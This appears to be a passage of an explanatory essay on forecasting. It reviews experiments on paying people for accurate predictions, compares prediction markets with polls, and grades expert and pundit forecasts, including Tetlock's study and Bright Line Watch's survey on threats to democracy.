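Researchers often ask participants in laboratory experiments to predict what other people will do in a game. In *The effects of (incentivized) belief elicitation in public goods experiments* (Gächter and Renner, 2010), players decided how much to contribute to a common fund and predicted what others would contribute. Players who could earn money for accurate predictions made more accurate ones. But they also tended to contribute more than players whose predictions were unpaid, so the payment changed the behaviour being predicted. This would rarely matter for a forecast of national inflation,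 but it could matter when a company pays its own staff to predict whether they will finish a project on time.

Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021), in *Experimental methods*, reviewed experiments that compared paid with unpaid answers. They found only two with credible statistics in which a complicated payment method produced better answers than no payment. In one of them, Wang (2011), participants watched five rounds of a game and estimated the probability of each choice in the next five. Only the paid predictions were better than random guesses, and their correlation with the actual choices was just 0.077. The unpaid predictions were closer to 50%, which Wang interpreted as a sign of randomness. Charness and colleagues reply that people who don't know what a stranger will do should say something close to 50%.

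In the other experiment, Massoni and colleagues (2014) asked people which of two circles contained more dots and how confident they were. Some unpaid participants left their confidence at the default setting of 75%, a clear sign of carelessness. Compared with no payment, one payment method improved confidence judgements, while another, which used a quadratic rule like the Brier score, made them worse on almost every measure.

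Payment made little difference in another experiment, in which Sonnemans and Offerman (2001) let people spin a hidden wheel of fortune up to 20 times before estimating how much of it was blue. Paid and unpaid people made nearly identical estimates on average, and soon spun the wheel about equally often. Spinning took little effort and the task was interesting enough that people were careful without being paid.

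### Saying what one believes

An *expressive answer* is one people give to support their side or vent a feeling, even though they know or suspect it is wrong. Suppose a government's supporters say unemployment is 4% and its opponents say 8%. If both groups say 6% when paid for correct answers, at least some of the original gap did not reflect their beliefs.

Grewenig and colleagues cite two experiments, by Bullock and colleagues (2015) and Prior and colleagues (2015), which found that paying for correct answers can reduce partisan bias in answers about political facts. These results suggest that some disagreement between supporters of different parties in unpaid surveys is insincere.

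A smaller gap could have several causes. Some people may have known the truth and stopped giving the answer that favored their party. Others may not have thought about the question until money was at stake. Still others may distrust official statistics but give the official figure because it earns the money. Their answers become more accurate by the survey's standard but no more sincere.

Inflation forecasts may have the same problem. When people in the experiment by Drobot and colleagues said that prices would rise by 10%, some may have meant the prices they noticed in shops. Tying a bonus to an official index made clear which measure counted. The bonus may have improved their forecasts partly by clarifying the question, as a resolution rule does in a forecasting tournament.

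In Murphy's terms, payment can improve a forecast's consistency with the forecaster's own judgement without improving its quality. According to Charness and colleagues, Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2014) found roughly this pattern when they asked players in a bargaining game to predict one another's behaviour and compared several payment methods with no payment. The paid predictions fitted the players' own decisions better, which suggests that they were closer to what the players really thought, but they were not significantly more accurate.

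Drobot and colleagues ran a similar test in their follow-up survey. People who expect higher prices should plan to spend more dollars over the year. They found this relationship among people offered an accuracy bonus, but no clear one among the rest. This is weak evidence that the bonus made forecasts more sincere, because the relationship in the bonus group was only marginally significant and the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

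Payment should therefore help most with predictions that people make for effect. Pundits who tell a friendly audience that the other party will wreck the economy may privately expect a mild slowdown, and a bonus for accuracy would give them a reason to say so. But it would give sincere partisans no reason to change their forecasts, because they already expect to be right.

### When the payment rule makes answers worse

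A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts, but people will respond as the mathematics predicts only if they understand the rule or trust whoever explains it. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people respond this way to the popular *binarized scoring rule*. The rule turns a forecast into a chance of winning a fixed prize, equal to 1 minus half the Brier score. Economists like it because honest forecasting is the best strategy even for people who dislike risk, as long as they want the best overall chance of winning.

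Danz and colleagues told students the odds that a computer had chosen a red urn instead of a blue one, then asked them for those same odds, with an $8 prize at stake. A student who had just heard that the chance of red was 8 in 10 only had to answer 80%.

One group saw exactly how each answer would affect the chance of winning. An answer of 80% gave a 96% chance of the prize if the urn was red and a 36% chance if it was blue. An answer of 70% gave 91% and 51%. For someone who knows that red has an 80% chance, the overall chance of winning is

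0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 36% = 84%

with the honest answer, and

0.8 × 91% + 0.2 × 51% = 83%

with the false one. Lying by ten percentage points therefore cost one percentage point of an $8 prize, or 8 cents. In return it made the unlucky outcome much less painful.

Students gave a false answer 41.5% of the time, and their false answers tended to be too close to 50%. Some explained that answering 50% guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn the computer had chosen. When another group was told only that honesty would give them the best chance of winning, without any numbers, the rate of false answers was 21.7%. Only one of the 60 students in that group asked to see the details afterwards.

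A third group also started without numbers but saw after each round what its answers had earned. Its rate of false answers began at the same 21.7% and rose to 34.2% by the last two rounds. The students could do the task from the start but became less honest as they learned how the payments worked.

The experiment shows that giving people the details of a payment rule can do harm. It doesn't show that payment is worse than no payment, because the students who saw the numbers and those who didn't could win the same prize. If the same thing happened with real forecasts, a table of payoffs would make confident forecasters state less confidence than they have. An organiser could avoid some of this by leaving out the table and telling forecasters that honest answers score best.

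Two online experiments compare these rules with unpaid or flat-fee answers. In *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, Burdea and Woon (2021) asked 470 online workers for the probabilities of simple events, such as whether a die would show six or less. Workers on a flat fee gave the exact answer 59.5% of the time, compared with 61.6% for those paid by the binarized rule and 53.6% for those paid by another well-known rule, which offers a choice between betting on the event and a lottery. The differences were not statistically significant. The groups paid by the two rules took about a quarter longer to finish, mostly because they had to read and answer questions about how they would be paid.

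These averages combine workers who responded differently to payment for accuracy. Burdea and Woon estimate that attentive, numerate people with a college degree gave the right answer 87% of the time on a flat fee, and paying for accuracy did not improve on this. Both payment rules improved the answers of people without a degree. Neither rule helped people with poor number skills, who were much less accurate under all three schemes.

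Paying for accuracy also changed how likely workers thought it was that statements about history and politics were true, such as the false claim that West Virginia had belonged to the Confederacy. Compared with the flat fee, the binarized rule reduced the share of 50% answers by 8.5 percentage points and increased the share on the correct side of 50% by 8.8 points. If people had moved away from 50% at random, only about half of them would have ended up on the correct side. The increase suggests that many people who said 50% for a flat fee knew more than that but hadn't bothered to work out what they thought.

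In a later experiment, *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026), people reporting known odds made larger errors when paid under the binarized rule than when unpaid. The lottery-based rule also reduced accuracy, but by less. Good number skills protected people from errors under the lottery rule but not under the binarized one, according to 190researchblog's summary of the experiment, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*

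Charness and colleagues suspect that the main problem is complex payment rules, and that simple payments, such as a fixed reward for any answer close to the truth, would work better. They note that few researchers have tested this. Drobot and colleagues chose simple rules for the same reason, but such rules can reward the wrong answer.

After the first inflation question, Drobot and colleagues showed everyone the Federal Reserve's forecasts and then asked them to give a probability for each of ten ranges of inflation. Some people earned a bonus of $10 multiplied by the probability they had given to the correct range. Metaculus warns against this rule because it rewards exaggeration.

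In the main analysis, people on the flat fee closed about 92% of the gap between their first forecast and the Federal Reserve's, and the bonus closed about 4 percentage points more. Drobot and colleagues report that people paid the bonus learned three times as much from the Federal Reserve's forecasts, but this result appears only after they subtract the change that came from switching from one number to ten ranges. The extra movement could be partly exaggeration, since the payment rule also rewarded people for concentrating probability on one range.

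The rule for the first question has a subtler flaw. Halving the bonus for every point of error doesn't always reward people for stating their median, the value they think inflation is equally likely to be above or below, although Drobot and colleagues say it does. Suppose a person thinks there is a 40% chance of 2% inflation, a 30% chance of 6% and a 30% chance of 10%. The median is 6%, but answering 6% earns an expected $3.44 and answering 2% earns $4.20. The rule rewards people for picking a likely value and ignoring distant possibilities. Many people who worry about inflation think it will probably be low but could be very high, so the rule could have lowered their answers even if they didn't think any harder. But few people probably worked this out in a short survey, and the flaw can't explain why they also became better at reporting past inflation.

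### Which forecasts payment helps

Only a few of the randomised comparisons are about future events.

| Study | What people judged | Future event? | Effect of accuracy payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drobot and colleagues | Inflation over the next year | Yes | Better average, fewer wild answers |
| Roth and Wohlfart | Recessions | Yes | No apparent effect |
| Andre and colleagues | Inflation and unemployment, as experts forecast them | Partly | Inflation answers closer to experts', no effect for unemployment |
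| Gächter and Renner | Other players' contributions | Choices not yet revealed | More accurate |
| Wang | Other players' choices | Rounds not yet shown | Slightly better than unpaid |
| Grewenig and colleagues | Earnings and school spending | No | Better on spending only |
| Bullock and colleagues, Prior and colleagues | Political facts | No | Less partisan bias |
| Burdea and Woon | Known odds and factual statements | No | No average gain on odds, fewer 50% answers on facts |
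| Banko-Ferran and colleagues | Known odds | No | Larger errors |

Payment helped most when the unpaid answers were careless or partisan. The public's inflation forecasts were so scattered that a little attention improved them greatly, and payment gave partisans a reason not to slant their answers. Payment did little for people who were already trying. This fits a finding by Armantier and colleagues (2015), as reported by Drobot and colleagues, that people's unpaid inflation forecasts generally matched the investments they made with real money, except among the less educated.

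The experiments don't test some of the ways money can affect predictions outside the laboratory. The bonuses were small, from about a third of a euro to $10, and most people answered once. Traders in a real-money prediction market can also see prices and choose which questions to bet on. A prize for finishing first can reward risky forecasts that a bonus for accuracy would not.

A bonus is also a weaker incentive when it is paid later. To compensate participants for waiting a year, Drobot and colleagues assumed that people value money a year away at 80% of its present value. If people discounted later years at the same rate, a $10 bonus for a forecast about the next twenty years would be worth about 11 cents today, and very few people would spend an evening on research for that amount.

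Bonuses might work better indirectly, by improving answers to questions that carry no bonus. In the follow-up survey, Drobot and colleagues also asked for inflation three years ahead and paid no one for accuracy on that question. People who could earn a bonus on the one-year question gave an average three-year forecast of 4.24%, compared with 6.95% among the rest. The difference between the averages could be chance (*p* = 0.07), but the bonus group's forecasts were also clearly less scattered. The bonus may have led people to think more about both questions.

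## Do prediction markets beat simply asking people?

In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay out if a particular event happens. Traders can expect to profit only if they know something that the price doesn't yet reflect, whereas an accuracy bonus depends only on the forecaster's answer and the outcome. In a *prediction poll*, an organiser asks people for probabilities and combines them. Many economists expect markets to be more accurate, because traders who are wrong lose money. In experiments, market prices have beaten a plain average of people's answers, but not an average that gives more weight to people with good past scores.

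### How a price becomes a probability

*Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a contract that pays $100 if Hillary Clinton wins the 2016 US presidential election and nothing if she loses. If the latest buyer paid $60, the price implies a 60% chance that she will win. A trader who believes the chance is 75% expects to make $15 on each contract bought at that price (0.75 × $100 − $60), so they have a reason to buy, which pushes the price up. Anyone who believes the chance is 50% has a reason to sell.

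A $10,000 bet moves a prediction market's price more than a $10 bet, and people who don't trade have no effect on it, so the price is not an average of everyone's opinion. Reading the price as a probability also assumes that traders care only about expected profit. Someone who is afraid of losing $60 may refuse to pay that much for a contract they think is worth $75.

According to *Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004), a market gives people reasons to reveal what they believe and to look for information, and it combines their opinions. Real money should encourage research and lead people to bet more when they are more confident. But it also gives more influence to the rich, who may have inherited their money or earned it in ways unrelated to forecasting. In a play-money market, traders usually start with the same amount and can become rich only by predicting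 well.

Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, show how a market can benefit when some traders have more influence than others. Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, supplied data on its trades in the month before the 2024 presidential election. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris and had the lowest returns of any group. People who traded more than 5,000 times put 64% of their money in the main contracts on Donald Trump and had the highest returns. They accounted for 79% of the money traded, so the one-time traders had little effect on the price. A plain average would have given each one-time trader the same weight as each of the heaviest traders.

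### Real money against play money

Servan-Schreiber and his co-authors compared two websites during the 2003 American football season. People bet their own money on TradeSports and play money on NewsFutures, where the richest players could spend it in monthly auctions on prizes worth a few hundred dollars. For each of 208 games, the researchers recorded the last price on each site before noon on game day.

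The play-money and real-money sites both had a Brier score of 0.438 (converted from the points of an online forecasting contest). The contestants' average forecast scored 0.453, and always saying 50% would have scored 0.5. The researchers also entered both sets of prices in the contest, against 1,947 people. The play-money prices finished the season sixth and the real-money prices eighth. The contestants' average forecast ranked 39th, so averaging people's forecasts without any trading beat about 98% of the contestants.

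The tie is fairly convincing for football. Prices on the two sites differed by only 3.4 percentage points on average, so over 208 games the margin of error in the gap between their Brier scores is roughly 0.01. But football is unusual because fans follow it for pleasure and newspapers cover every team in detail. Betting money improves forecasts less when people would do the research anyway.

Servan-Schreiber also had a commercial interest in the result, because he co-founded NewsFutures and has run play-money markets ever since. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) recalls that one of his co-authors, the economist Justin Wolfers, bet a bottle of Californian wine on real money and lost.

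A follow-up by Rosenbloom and Notz (2006), described in Gruca, Berg and Cipriano's *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets* (2008), again found no significant difference between real-money and play-money markets for North American team sports. But real-money markets were significantly more accurate at predicting whether the Dow Jones share index would rise or fall on a given day, and on a small set of other events that included politics, golf and tennis. Rosenbloom and Notz suggested that bookmakers' odds guide traders on both kinds of site in team games, while on other subjects people with good information go where they can make money from it. They also thought that real-money traders who keep losing eventually run out of money and leave, while losing play-money traders stay.

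Gruca and colleagues compared forecasts of the box-office takings of 19 films from the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money game, and the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people could trade with up to $500 of real money. On the night before release, the average error was 31% for play money and 41% for real money, as a share of the midpoint between forecast and outcome. The difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.067). Only people with an academic affiliation could trade on the real-money site. In about half of its markets, all the traders were business students using $5 or $10 that the organisers had given them, so the study was a poor test of what happens when people risk their own savings.

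The same study also tested whether play-money markets improve as good forecasters accumulate wealth. The Hollywood Stock Exchange's forecasts did not get significantly better across more than 500 films released between 1999 and 2002. The number of players grew rapidly over that period, so newcomers' mistakes may have cancelled out any improvement.

When real-money and play-money markets run on different websites, differences in accuracy may come from their customers. Diemer and Poblete Lavanchy (2010), in *Real-money vs. play-money forecasting accuracy in online prediction markets*, reduced this problem by studying iPredict, a platform that offered both kinds of contract. Across all 44,169 trading observations, play money was slightly more accurate, but not significantly. When they compared contracts on the same events, real money was significantly more accurate. The matched comparison deserves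 more weight, since the play-money contracts may have covered easier events overall.

Real money therefore seems to help on some subjects and make no difference on others. But play-money traders are still scored, unlike people who are simply asked for a forecast. Their balance shows how well they have predicted so far and limits how much they can influence the next price.

### Comparing today's exchanges

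Polymarket and Kalshi, the largest real-money exchanges, now handle billions of dollars a month, but most of this money has little to do with the questions that forecasting researchers study. According to Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026), about 90% of Kalshi's trading volume is sports betting.

Platforms are hard to compare fairly because they list different questions. *Calibration City*, by a developer known as wasabipesto, addresses this by matching 931 markets across Kalshi, Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus. Manifold uses play money, while Metaculus asks people for probabilities and has no trading. By about mid-2025, Kalshi was ahead overall, but only by a few percent. Kalshi and Polymarket did well on sports, and Metaculus was best on science. Manifold ranked low, though its co-founder Austin Chen was one of the project's donors.

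Servan-Schreiber's current play-money market, Hypermind, seems to do better. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) reports converted Brier scores, adjusted for the mix of topics, of 0.238 for Hypermind, 0.310 for Polymarket and 0.302 for Kalshi. He claims only that the three are about equal, because the questions differed.

Caution is also warranted because Hypermind's figure treats each option in a multiple-choice question as a separate yes-or-no question. Someone who knows nothing about a race between ten candidates can give each of them 10% and average 0.18, because nine of the ten answers are an easy "no". A platform with many long lists of options will therefore look more accurate than one with few.

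The 2024 US election produced conflicting evidence about the exchanges. Crane and Strumpf report that in the final month, four markets without tight betting limits scored between 0.332 and 0.370 on the national race. PredictIt, which limited each trader to $850 per contract, scored 0.438, and three statistical models based on opinion polls scored between 0.482 and 0.504 (all converted). This ranking fits the idea that money improves accuracy, but all of these forecasts were about one event, which Trump won, so it shows only which forecasters gave him the best chances. A Harris victory would have reversed it.

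In their figures for the House of Representatives, however, FiveThirtyEight's model beat Kalshi's contracts on 24 districts, 0.384 to 0.482 (converted). Those contracts attracted only $236,000 in total. Crane and Strumpf attribute the result to the small amount of money, although they accept that the sample is too small to rule out a bad week for the market.

In *Prediction Markets?*, Clinton and Huang studied more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the same campaign. They report that 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's, in a passage quoted in Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets*. A Kalshi spokesman told DL News, for *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, that the study "completely misunderstands prediction markets". PredictIt's traders were not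 necessarily better, because each exchange chose its own contracts and some chose easier ones. A more damaging finding is that identical contracts had different prices on different exchanges. If traders were quick to exploit every mistake, they would have bought the cheaper contract and sold the more expensive one until the gap closed.

### A randomised comparison

The best evidence on markets and polls comes from the Good Judgment Project, which randomly assigned people to one or the other. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) reports the results. More than 2,400 people forecast 261 events over two seasons of the IARPA tournament. Some traded in a market that ranked them by earnings. Others stated probabilities, alone or in teams, and were ranked by Brier score. Atanasov told Penn Today, in *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, that the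 comparison excluded the superforecasters, so a few exceptional people did not decide the result.

Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the polls in both seasons. But the team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good past scores, and adjusted the resulting probabilities. The polls had their biggest advantage early in long-running questions.

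*Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024), a later study of the same tournament, complicates this result. It compared team polls with a different kind of market, in which a computer program always offers to buy or sell at a price set by a formula. This helps when there are few traders, because nobody has to wait for a partner. These markets and the team polls were about equally accurate. Accuracy depended much more on whether the forecasters were an elite group than on whether they traded or answered a poll.

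All of these people were scored, by earnings or by Brier score. The experiment compares two ways of combining scored forecasts, so it provides no evidence that a casual survey would match a market.

### Asking the traders what they believe

Dana and colleagues came closer to testing unrewarded opinions. They studied 535 volunteers whom the Good Judgment Project had randomly assigned to a market in the tournament's third year. The market covered 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether Turkey would ratify a new constitution by a certain date. Traders had to state the probability of the event on a scale from 0 to 100 before placing an order, so the researchers could compare the market price with the stated beliefs of the people who produced it.

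Traders earned nothing for stating accurate beliefs. They received a $250 gift card if they traded on at least 25 events, however well they did, and competed for a place on the leaderboard and the chance to become superforecasters. They still seem to have taken the question about their beliefs fairly seriously, since only 16% of orders were trades they should have expected to lose money on, given the belief they had just stated.

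Dana and colleagues combined the beliefs in several steps.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Plain average of all stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Most recent 20% of beliefs only | 0.249 |
| Recent beliefs, weighted by track record | 0.217 |
| Recent, weighted and extremised beliefs | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Average of the market price and the extremised beliefs | 0.210 |

The first step removes old information. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and a plain average gives a forecast from the first week the same weight as one from yesterday. A market price doesn't have this problem, because each trade sets a new price.

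The second step gives more weight to people with better scores on questions that have already resolved. Each trader received a weight from 0.1 for the worst record to 1 for the best, which the researchers then raised to the fourth power. A trader with an initial weight of 0.5 had a final weight of 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, so sixteen such traders together had the same weight as one trader with the best record. Based on the notes to the results, people who updated more often also appear to have received more weight.

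The last step, *extremising*, moves the combined probability away from 50%. Suppose that two people start out thinking an event is equally likely to happen or not. Each then finds a different piece of evidence that makes it twice as likely to happen as not, so both say 67%. Their average is also 67%, but someone who knew both pieces of evidence would put the odds at four to one, or 80%. Dana and colleagues used the formula

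*p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²),

where *p* is the combined probability before the adjustment. This squares the odds, so it turns 67% into 80%. It would make the forecast worse if both people had read the same newspaper article, because their agreement would then be no extra evidence. The researchers chose the size of the adjustment using data from an earlier year, so they did not fit it to the questions they were testing.

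The final score of 0.210 is better than the market's 0.227, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.15). Dana and colleagues call it a 12% reduction, although by their own figures it is about 7%. They equate it to giving the correct answer a probability of 67.6% rather than 66.3%.

The average of the market price and the extremised beliefs also scored 0.210, significantly better than the price alone (*p* = 0.004). Although the beliefs alone had the same score, the result was clearer for the average because the average beat the price more consistently across questions. The traders evidently knew something that the price did not reflect.

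### Why this does not vindicate casual opinion

The traders in the experiment forecast as well as the market without any reward for accuracy when their beliefs were combined carefully, but that combining used scores to weight traders by their track records. Without those weights, the recent beliefs scored 0.249, worse than the market. Dana and colleagues do not report the result of extremising the beliefs without weighting them first. If extremising had helped as much as it did after weighting, the score would have been about 0.242, still worse than the market.

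The traders' beliefs also contained the market's information. Before stating a probability, each trader could see the last price and the best current offers to buy and sell, so someone with no opinion could just repeat the price. As the researchers intended, traders had the same information when they traded and when they answered, but this meant their beliefs were not independent of the market. The same people might have been much less accurate if they had never seen a price.

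Even the plain average came from tournament volunteers, like those in the experiment by Chang and colleagues. The traders' earnings appeared on a leaderboard, and they had good reason to think about the probability because they were about to bet on it. Those who stated the most accurate beliefs also tended to earn the most (*r* = 0.55).

The experiment does show that forecasters may not need a separate reward for each answer. Asking people for a probability works well if they already have a reason to think about the question and no reason to mislead anyone. Dana and colleagues suggest that firms could forecast their own affairs this way. They warn that it may fail when people are unmotivated or want to misrepresent their beliefs, and both may be true of a pundit.

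Studies of scientific replication also compare asking with trading. Researchers invite academics to predict whether an experiment will produce the same finding when another team repeats it. Dana and colleagues cite Camerer and colleagues (2018) as evidence that small markets of academics can do this successfully. Camerer and colleagues also surveyed the participants, whose answers predicted the replications almost as well as the market prices did. The participants were judging work in or near their own field, on questions the researchers were about to settle.

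Surveys of professional economists also do about as well as markets. Fortune (2026) reports on a working paper in which Kalshi's forecasts of inflation and unemployment had almost the same errors as Bloomberg's survey of forecasters. Economists in such surveys do not bet on their answers, but they make similar forecasts every month and soon find out whether they were right.

### When prices fall behind

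Dana and colleagues found that combined beliefs were more accurate than prices in the first half of a question's duration, scoring 0.232 against 0.271 (lower is better). In the second half, prices were slightly more accurate, scoring 0.185 against 0.191. Prices did worse when there was a wide gap between buyers' offers and sellers' asking prices, a sign that few people want to trade.

Markets have a known weakness on distant events, because traders have to tie up their money until the outcome. Suppose a contract will almost certainly pay $100 in five years. If traders can earn about 4.6% a year elsewhere, they will pay no more than about $80 for it, and anyone who reads the price as a probability will think there is a 20% chance that the event won't happen. A poll avoids this problem because respondents don't have to put up any money.

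Tied-up funds do not seem to explain much of the gap in this experiment, though, because they should mainly distort calibration, and the beliefs' early advantage came mostly from better discrimination. Dana and colleagues also considered whether the price was missing information from traders whose offers nobody had accepted. Including those traders' beliefs did not improve the combined forecast, so the useful information came from people whose trades had already gone through.

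## How accurate are expert forecasts that nobody scored at the time?

The traders and forecasters in those experiments knew that an organiser would grade them. Most experts who make predictions don't expect to be graded, but researchers have sometimes gone back and graded their forecasts.

### Tetlock's political experts

Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from political experts in the 1980s and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He recruited 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. According to Collins's summary of the book, *Expert Political judgment*, they typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. Each question had three possible answers, such as a government losing ground, holding steady or gaining at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them. Over almost twenty years,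 Tetlock collected about 82,000 probabilities, or answers to roughly 27,000 questions.

Assigning equal probabilities to the three answers on a three-way question requires no knowledge and gives a Brier score of 0.667. According to Collins, the experts barely outperformed this strategy. They did better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but neither years of experience nor forecasting in their own field made them more accurate.

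In *Long range subjective probability*, Tetlock writes that the book showed that specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, and had trouble beating simple extrapolation from past frequencies when they predicted changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. He rejects the broader conclusion, drawn by some reviewers, that the experts were no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. The experts' accuracy fell as the events got further in the future, a pattern Tetlock later studied over much longer periods.

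The experts' style of thinking mattered more than their credentials. Tetlock distinguished hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, from foxes, who combine many small and sometimes conflicting ideas. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination. When an outcome surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs by about 59% of the amount their earlier probabilities implied, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

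Many experts also remembered giving higher probabilities to the actual outcomes than they had. Tetlock could catch this because he had their original probabilities. When a commentator with no written record makes the same mistake, neither the commentator nor anyone else may notice.

Tetlock found that experts in demand from the media were more overconfident than their less prominent colleagues. Producers may prefer guests who tell a simple story with conviction, and these tend to be hedgehogs. The experts answered Tetlock anonymously, so their overconfidence was probably sincere. Their public predictions could be worse if they exaggerate on television, or better if attaching their names makes them more careful. The study doesn't show which is true, because Tetlock didn't score anyone publicly.

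### Pundits and futurists

Students at Hamilton College graded 472 predictions that 26 columnists, politicians and television commentators had made in the sixteen months around the 2008 US election (*Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?*, 2011). Only nine of the 26 did better than a coin toss. Nate Silver found a similar result in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) when he checked nearly 1,000 predictions by panellists on *The McLaughlin Group*, a political talk show. Excluding those he couldn't grade, 338 were mostly or completely true and 338 were mostly or completely false.

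A coin toss is a crude standard because some predictions are much easier than others. The 2008 predictions also weren't independent, since one Democratic victory made many of them come true. The panellists' clearest fault is overconfidence, since pundits who are right half the time usually sound much surer than that.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright's 2002 review found that fewer than half had arrived on time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had.

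The result can also depend on who grades the forecasts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and judged 86% of them correct or essentially correct. When the researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to assess Kurzweil's predictions for the same year, they rated fewer than half as true or weakly true. The predictions had no resolution rules, which left room for Kurzweil to be generous or the volunteers to be harsh.

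### Social scientists and grant-makers

At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers asked social scientists and members of the public how it would affect society and people's wellbeing, then checked the predictions six months and a year later. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Experts Struggle to Accurately Forecast Societal Change*, the scientists were no more accurate than the public and often less so. It adds that even experts tend to rely on intuition when asked for a single quick prediction.

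Some of the same researchers then gave social scientists a better chance in a tournament with 86 teams, reported in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023). Each team received 39 months of past data and made monthly forecasts for a year on up to 12 measures, such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. The organisers also gave the data to 802 members of the public, and compared both groups' forecasts with those of three simple statistical models.

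The scientists were again no more accurate than the public on average, even though the forecasts had fixed rules and the teams had time to analyse the data. They beat all three models on only one of the 12 measures, explicit bias about gender and careers. The tournament may still have helped both groups, because the members of the public were also answering a structured survey with good data.

Six months later, 120 teams entered a second round, with feedback on the first. They beat all three models on five measures. The feedback may have helped, but the teams also had data from the pandemic and a shorter period to forecast, so its effect is unclear. Only one of the top teams from the first round was among the winners of the second, which suggests that a year of scores on a few questions is a poor guide to skill.

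Teams were more accurate when a member had published research on the topic, but feeling like an expert did not improve accuracy. UCLA Anderson Review also reports that social scientists were often eager to make predictions in the media about topics outside their own fields. About 80% of those in the tournaments had never forecast before.

Open Philanthropy's grant staff are closer to ordinary professionals making plans. Their predictions about the grants they recommend scored only about 13% better than always saying 50%. That improvement came mostly from good calibration, and they lacked knowledge about which grants would succeed. Staff write their own questions, so they may choose unusually hard or easy ones. They also expect somebody to look at the record, which gives them some of the accountability that pundits lack.

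### Warnings about American democracy

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, regularly asks several hundred of their colleagues how likely various threats to it are. Years passed before anyone checked the forecasts. Little graded those from four earlier surveys in *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, published with the group's November 2024 survey.

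The surveys covered 82 events, and Little considered 73 of them clearly bad for democracy, such as election disputes leading to violence that killed more than ten people. For 69 of these, it was already clear whether the event had happened. The analysis covers those 69 events, which had about 254 forecasts each on average, or some 17,500 in total.

The experts gave these events an average probability of 45%, but only 22% of the events happened. The gap was widest in the October 2024 survey, where the average probability was 44% and only 11% of the events happened. Events that an expert rated below 10% happened about as often as predicted, but those rated between 40% and 50% happened less than a quarter of the time, and those rated above 90% happened only 61% of the time.

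Little gives errors on the 0 to 1 scale, including 0.20 for individual experts. The table doubles them and adds two simple strategies for comparison.

| Forecast | Brier score (converted) |
|---|---|
| Always saying 50% | 0.50 |
| Individual experts | 0.40 |
| Median of the experts | 0.34 |
| Always saying 22% | 0.34 |
| Individual experts, corrected for pessimism | 0.28 |
| Median of the experts, corrected for pessimism | 0.20 |

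The figure for individual experts may slightly understate their error. Little also says that their error was 13% lower than if they had always said 50%, which would make it about 0.43, almost the same as for Open Philanthropy's staff. With either figure, a person who gave every event a 22% chance would have beaten the typical expert and tied with the experts' median. Nobody knew the 22% in advance, but the comparison shows how much the pessimism reduced accuracy.

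Taking the median removes errors that differ from one expert to the next, but not errors they share. The group was very good at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Of the 40 events with a median below 50%, only one happened, the indictment of Joe Biden's son Hunter. Of the 16 with a median above 75%, 13 happened. If 22% of the 69 events happened, only about one of the 13 with medians from 50% to 75% did. The experts' main mistake was to describe rare events as slightly more likely than not.

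This kind of mistake is easy to correct once someone has scored the forecasts. Little fitted a curve that adjusts the experts' median forecast to match how often events with that median happened. It hardly changes a forecast of 98%, but lowers 70% to 41% and 50% to 14%. The corrected median's score of 0.20 probably overstates its accuracy, because he seems to have fitted the curve to the same 69 events he used to score it.

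Pessimism may not be the whole explanation. The experts might overestimate the chance of any unusual event, good or bad, and the surveys included only nine neutral events, too few to test this. But the experts who rated American democracy lowest also overestimated the threats most, which suggests that their political views played a part. Their forecasts were barely more accurate than giving every event a 50% chance. Specialists in American politics did best, though even they overestimated the threats by almost 20 percentage points.

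Experts who had completed ten or more surveys about democracy were more accurate than those who had completed one or two. Practice might have helped them even without scores, but people who keep answering these surveys may also follow the subject more closely.

The respondents had little reason to worry about being wrong. Bright Line Watch protects the anonymity of the political science faculty it surveys, and its reports don't mention paying them for accuracy or scoring them individually. Some may have used high probabilities to express alarm, as partisans do in unpaid surveys about political facts, but nobody has tested this by paying some of them for accuracy.

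### How the corrected forecasts fared

The first new forecasts to get the correction came from the November 2024 survey, reported in Bright Line Watch's *America Looks Ahead to a Second Trump Term* (2024). Many can't be graded yet because they have no deadline before Donald Trump's term ends in January 2029, but three have clear outcomes.

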